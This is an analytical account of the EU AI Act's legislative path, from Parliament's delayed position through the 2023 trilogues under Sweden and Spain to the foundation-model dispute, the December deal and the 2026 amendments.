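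The programme's promise was unconditional, although Parliament had to vote first. Johan Forssell, the Swedish trade minister, was more careful on 24 January before Parliament's internal market committee, one of the two committees leading on the bill. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Swedish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2023), the presidency "hopes to begin negotiations" on the AI Act.

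### Why Parliament was late

Parliament started slowly because its committees disagreed about which should lead, and two eventually shared the job. The internal market committee appointed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as its rapporteur (the member who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates on it), and the civil liberties committee appointed Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They published their draft report on 20 April 2022, almost a year after the Commission's proposal. By then, a third presidency was leading the Council's discussions of the bill.

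The date of the final vote then slipped several times. In January 2022 the vote was expected that November, according to *AI Act begins to take shape* (Brånby, 2022), an article for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise. By December 2022 it was expected around March 2023, according to Euractiv's *EU countries adopt a common position on Artificial Intelligence rulebook*. In April 2023 Table.Media reported that the committees would vote on 26 April and the full Parliament perhaps on 31 May, if the negotiators agreed in time.

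Parliament's political groups did not reach a common position on the AI Act until 27 April 2023. The two committees approved it on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

Events outside Parliament caused some of the later delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its general approach. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reported that new AI systems had prompted the rapporteurs to take up general-purpose AI, and that some members wanted a separate law on it. The Council had left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act. Parliament tried to write them into the law itself, which took longer and left the two sides further apart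 when negotiations began.

### The first trilogue

Negotiators held the first trilogue on 14 June, "immediately after the vote" in Parliament, according to a Council of the EU note of 10 July. The meeting came 190 days after the Council's general approach. The three institutions set out their priorities and gave their officials a broad mandate to work on the whole text. CDT Europe (2023), a digital rights group, called the trilogue a "handshake" meeting.

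Sweden met its testable goal with 16 days to spare, because a ceremonial first meeting was enough. The next trilogue was on 18 July, so Sweden would probably have missed the goal if the negotiators had not met on the day of the vote. It made little progress on the other half of its promise. By 10 July, ten days into Spain's term, officials had held only two technical meetings and had some informal contacts. Sweden could have done little more in the two weeks it had left.

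Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, had forecast this timetable in late May. She hoped for a first trilogue before the summer, in which case "we could have a result by the end of the year", according to Matos Neves (2023), in *EU Commission expects first bloc-wide AI law to be adopted this year*. Both predictions proved correct. The first was fairly safe because Parliament's committees had already voted, but the second was bolder, and she made it conditional on hard work. She also said that the Council was much closer to the Commission's proposal than Parliament was. On 29 June the Irish government allowed slightly more time, telling its parliament, the Oireachtas (2023), that all parties were willing to reach an agreement by the end of 2023 "or very early into 2024".

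### What Spain announced

Despite its reputation for ambition, Spain set no milestone for the AI Act in its official documents. In its programme, the Spanish Presidency of the Council of the EU (2023) undertook to "promote the work" on the Act but gave no date. Spanish officials had gone slightly further in a note to ministers on 26 May, the Council of the EU's *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2023). They called AI one of their main objectives and promised their "best effort" in the talks with Parliament. In the same note, they aimed to conclude negotiations on the Interoperable Europe Act, a law on connecting public digital services, and to ensure a general approach on cybersecurity rules for digital products. Slovenia had also set milestones for other digital bills but not for the AI Act two years earlier.

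The end-of-year deadline appears in other people's accounts of Spain's plans. Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act* (2023), a law firm's article from July, reported that Spain aimed to reach a deal before the end of 2023 and that the government had named concluding the talks as one of its main goals. The document it described closely resembles the note of 26 May, in which Spain promised only its best effort, so the firm may have made the wording firmer. But Luca Bertuzzi, a Euractiv journalist quoted in *EU AI Act* (2023), a commentary on Parliament's vote, read Spain's aims similarly, writing that Madrid had made finishing the law "its top digital priority". Agence Europe's *Spain to set out “Europeanist” programme during its EU Council Presidency* (2023) reported that Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, spoke on 30 June of "enormous ambition" to make progress and even achieve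 success on several files, including AI.

A deal by 31 December is therefore a fair test of whether Spain achieved what it wanted, though that deadline comes from reports, not a formal commitment. In June, Linklaters' *EU’s AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption* (2023) gave an earlier target of political agreement by November. That would have fitted the calendar CDT Europe published in July, in which the last scheduled trilogue was on 26 October.

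### From July to October

Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the negotiations for the Council. Officials worked from a table with four columns, showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and a draft agreement. They marked a row green once they had agreed on it at technical level and yellow if Parliament still had to check it. They put wording that depended on a bigger political question in square brackets or marked it red, to be settled later.

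The dates and results below come mainly from Agence Europe and the Council of the EU, which set out the state of the talks for ambassadors in a note of 25 September. The result for 24 October comes from the law firm Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

| Trilogue in 2023 | Presidency | What negotiators settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June | Sweden | Priorities, and a mandate for officials to start work |
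| 18 July | Spain | Less controversial parts, and most of the chapter on support for innovation |
| 2–3 October | Spain | Requirements for high-risk systems |
| 24 October | Spain | How to classify a system as high-risk |
| 6–8 December | Spain | The remaining disputes, including foundation models and police use of biometric identification |

Spain repeatedly asked ambassadors for permission to depart from the general approach. In July it wanted to accept Parliament's demand that every country set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It also wanted to accept a new duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but only for public bodies. Ambassadors revised the mandate on 14 July. Four days later the negotiators agreed on most of the innovation chapter, but the assessment duty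 seems to have remained unresolved, since Spain did not list it among the results.

For the October meetings, Spain proposed combining the two sides' approaches to classification. A system on the law's list of sensitive uses would count as high-risk by default. A provider could decide that its system was an exception, but it would have to document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities could check its decision. Parliament wanted to change the criteria for these exceptions, and the negotiators needed both October meetings to agree.

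There is little sign that Spain's general election on 23 July hindered the negotiations, a possibility Linklaters had raised. Officials held ten technical meetings between the July trilogue and late September, and before the election CDT Europe had already listed the next political round for early October.

In both July and September, Spain put off wording that depended on foundation models or on the exceptions for law enforcement. This was a sensible way to clear hundreds of rows of text, but it left the hardest questions for the end. On 24 October negotiators made progress but reached no deal, and they set 6 December for what they hoped would be the last round, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. They would therefore miss the November target.

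### The dispute over foundation models

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Parliament wanted the law to regulate them. Spain was working towards a tiered compromise, with stricter duties for the more powerful models.

In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against the tiered rules and wanted companies to regulate themselves through a code of conduct. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, described this as a U-turn made under pressure from the countries' own AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the whole law. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

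The warning was reasonable because the three countries had about 47 percent of the EU's population and needed only one more government to form a blocking minority. Spain could not ignore them, but if it gave them everything they wanted, Parliament might reject the deal.

Officials from the member states met on 23 November to try to resolve the impasse, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. Spain also split its request for a new mandate in two. Ambassadors received the part on law enforcement on 24 November, and the part on foundation models, supervision and penalties was due for discussion on 1 December, according to IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* (2023).

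Meanwhile, Spain took a hard line with Parliament. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, it made clear at a technical meeting on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Members of Parliament were exploring a stronger system, in which a new AI Office could examine a model's technical documentation and evaluate the model. Shortly before the ambassadors met, France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reported that the ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised mandate on 1 December.

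Negotiators had fixed the date of the final trilogue in October. The dispute did not change that date, but it used up much of the preparation time. Spain received its full mandate only five days before the session opened.

### Three days in December

The last trilogue opened at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Spain was confident of a deal, but some governments doubted that one session would be enough, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*.

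Negotiators were still talking on Friday after 32 hours of discussions. By then they had settled a number of points, but not the list of banned practices or the safeguards for police use of remote biometric identification, as Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators* reported. The November crisis had been about foundation models, but police powers prolonged the talks on the last day. Parliament had voted in June to ban real-time facial recognition in public places without exceptions, while governments wanted police to be able to use it in serious cases.

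The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. Parliament accepted exceptions for the police, limited to certain crimes and situations. The deal kept the tiered approach to foundation models. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes specific rules for general-purpose models and further rules for those with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk, with exceptions for open-source models. Spain had therefore agreed to more than the codes of conduct it had insisted on eleven days earlier.

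The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced the provisional agreement after "marathon" talks. The Council dates the deal to 9 December, so Spain met the end-of-year target with 22 days to spare. The talks took 178 days from the first trilogue, much less time than the Council's work on its general approach and slightly less than the wait for Parliament that followed that work. By then, 962 days had passed since the Commission's proposal. That is almost 32 months, about a year longer than the average bill takes to be signed.

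### Was the deadline worth keeping?

Critics of the December deadline argue, with some justification, that it produced an unfinished text. Spain had told ambassadors in July that time was too short for concrete drafts on two topics, so it would agree the main principles with Parliament and have officials write the articles afterwards. In December the negotiators did the same on a larger scale. Ambassadors did not receive the analysis of the final compromise text until 26 January 2024, seven weeks after the announcement and under Belgium's presidency. In July 2024 Table.Media wrote that the law still required "a whole range of secondary legislation". Two years later, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards that companies need were not in place, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*.

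The deadline explains why officials had to write articles after the politicians had reached a deal, but it explains much less about the missing standards. The Commission had built its proposal around technical standards from the start, and separate standards bodies had to write them, so a few more weeks of trilogues would not have produced them.

Negotiators also had little room to delay the deal beyond December. Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, 95 days after the deal was announced, and held its last session before the elections in late April. At the same pace, negotiators could have taken about six more weeks. A deal in late January might have been tidier, but any further delay would have risked leaving the vote to a new Parliament, possibly with different rapporteurs.

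That would not have killed the bill, since a new Parliament can take up unfinished business. The ePrivacy Regulation, proposed in 2017, survived the 2019 elections this way. But in December 2022 its negotiators still had no agreement because of political differences, according to Adriaansens and Van Huffelen. The AI Act's negotiators were much closer to agreement, but France, Germany and Italy had just shown how quickly support for a compromise could weaken. On balance, Spain was right to close the negotiations in December 2023. The stronger complaint is that it should have brought foundation models and police powers to ministers and ambassadors earlier in the autumn, which might have left time to draft the answers before announcing them.

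### From provisional agreement to law

The agreement still needed formal approval. Ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024 with few last-minute changes, according to Agence Europe. Parliament adopted it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The two institutions signed the law on 13 June. On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council followed on 29 June. The revision gives stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 to comply, and those built into products until August 2028. The deadline for the national sandboxes, which Spain had asked governments in July 2023 to accept, is now 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU.
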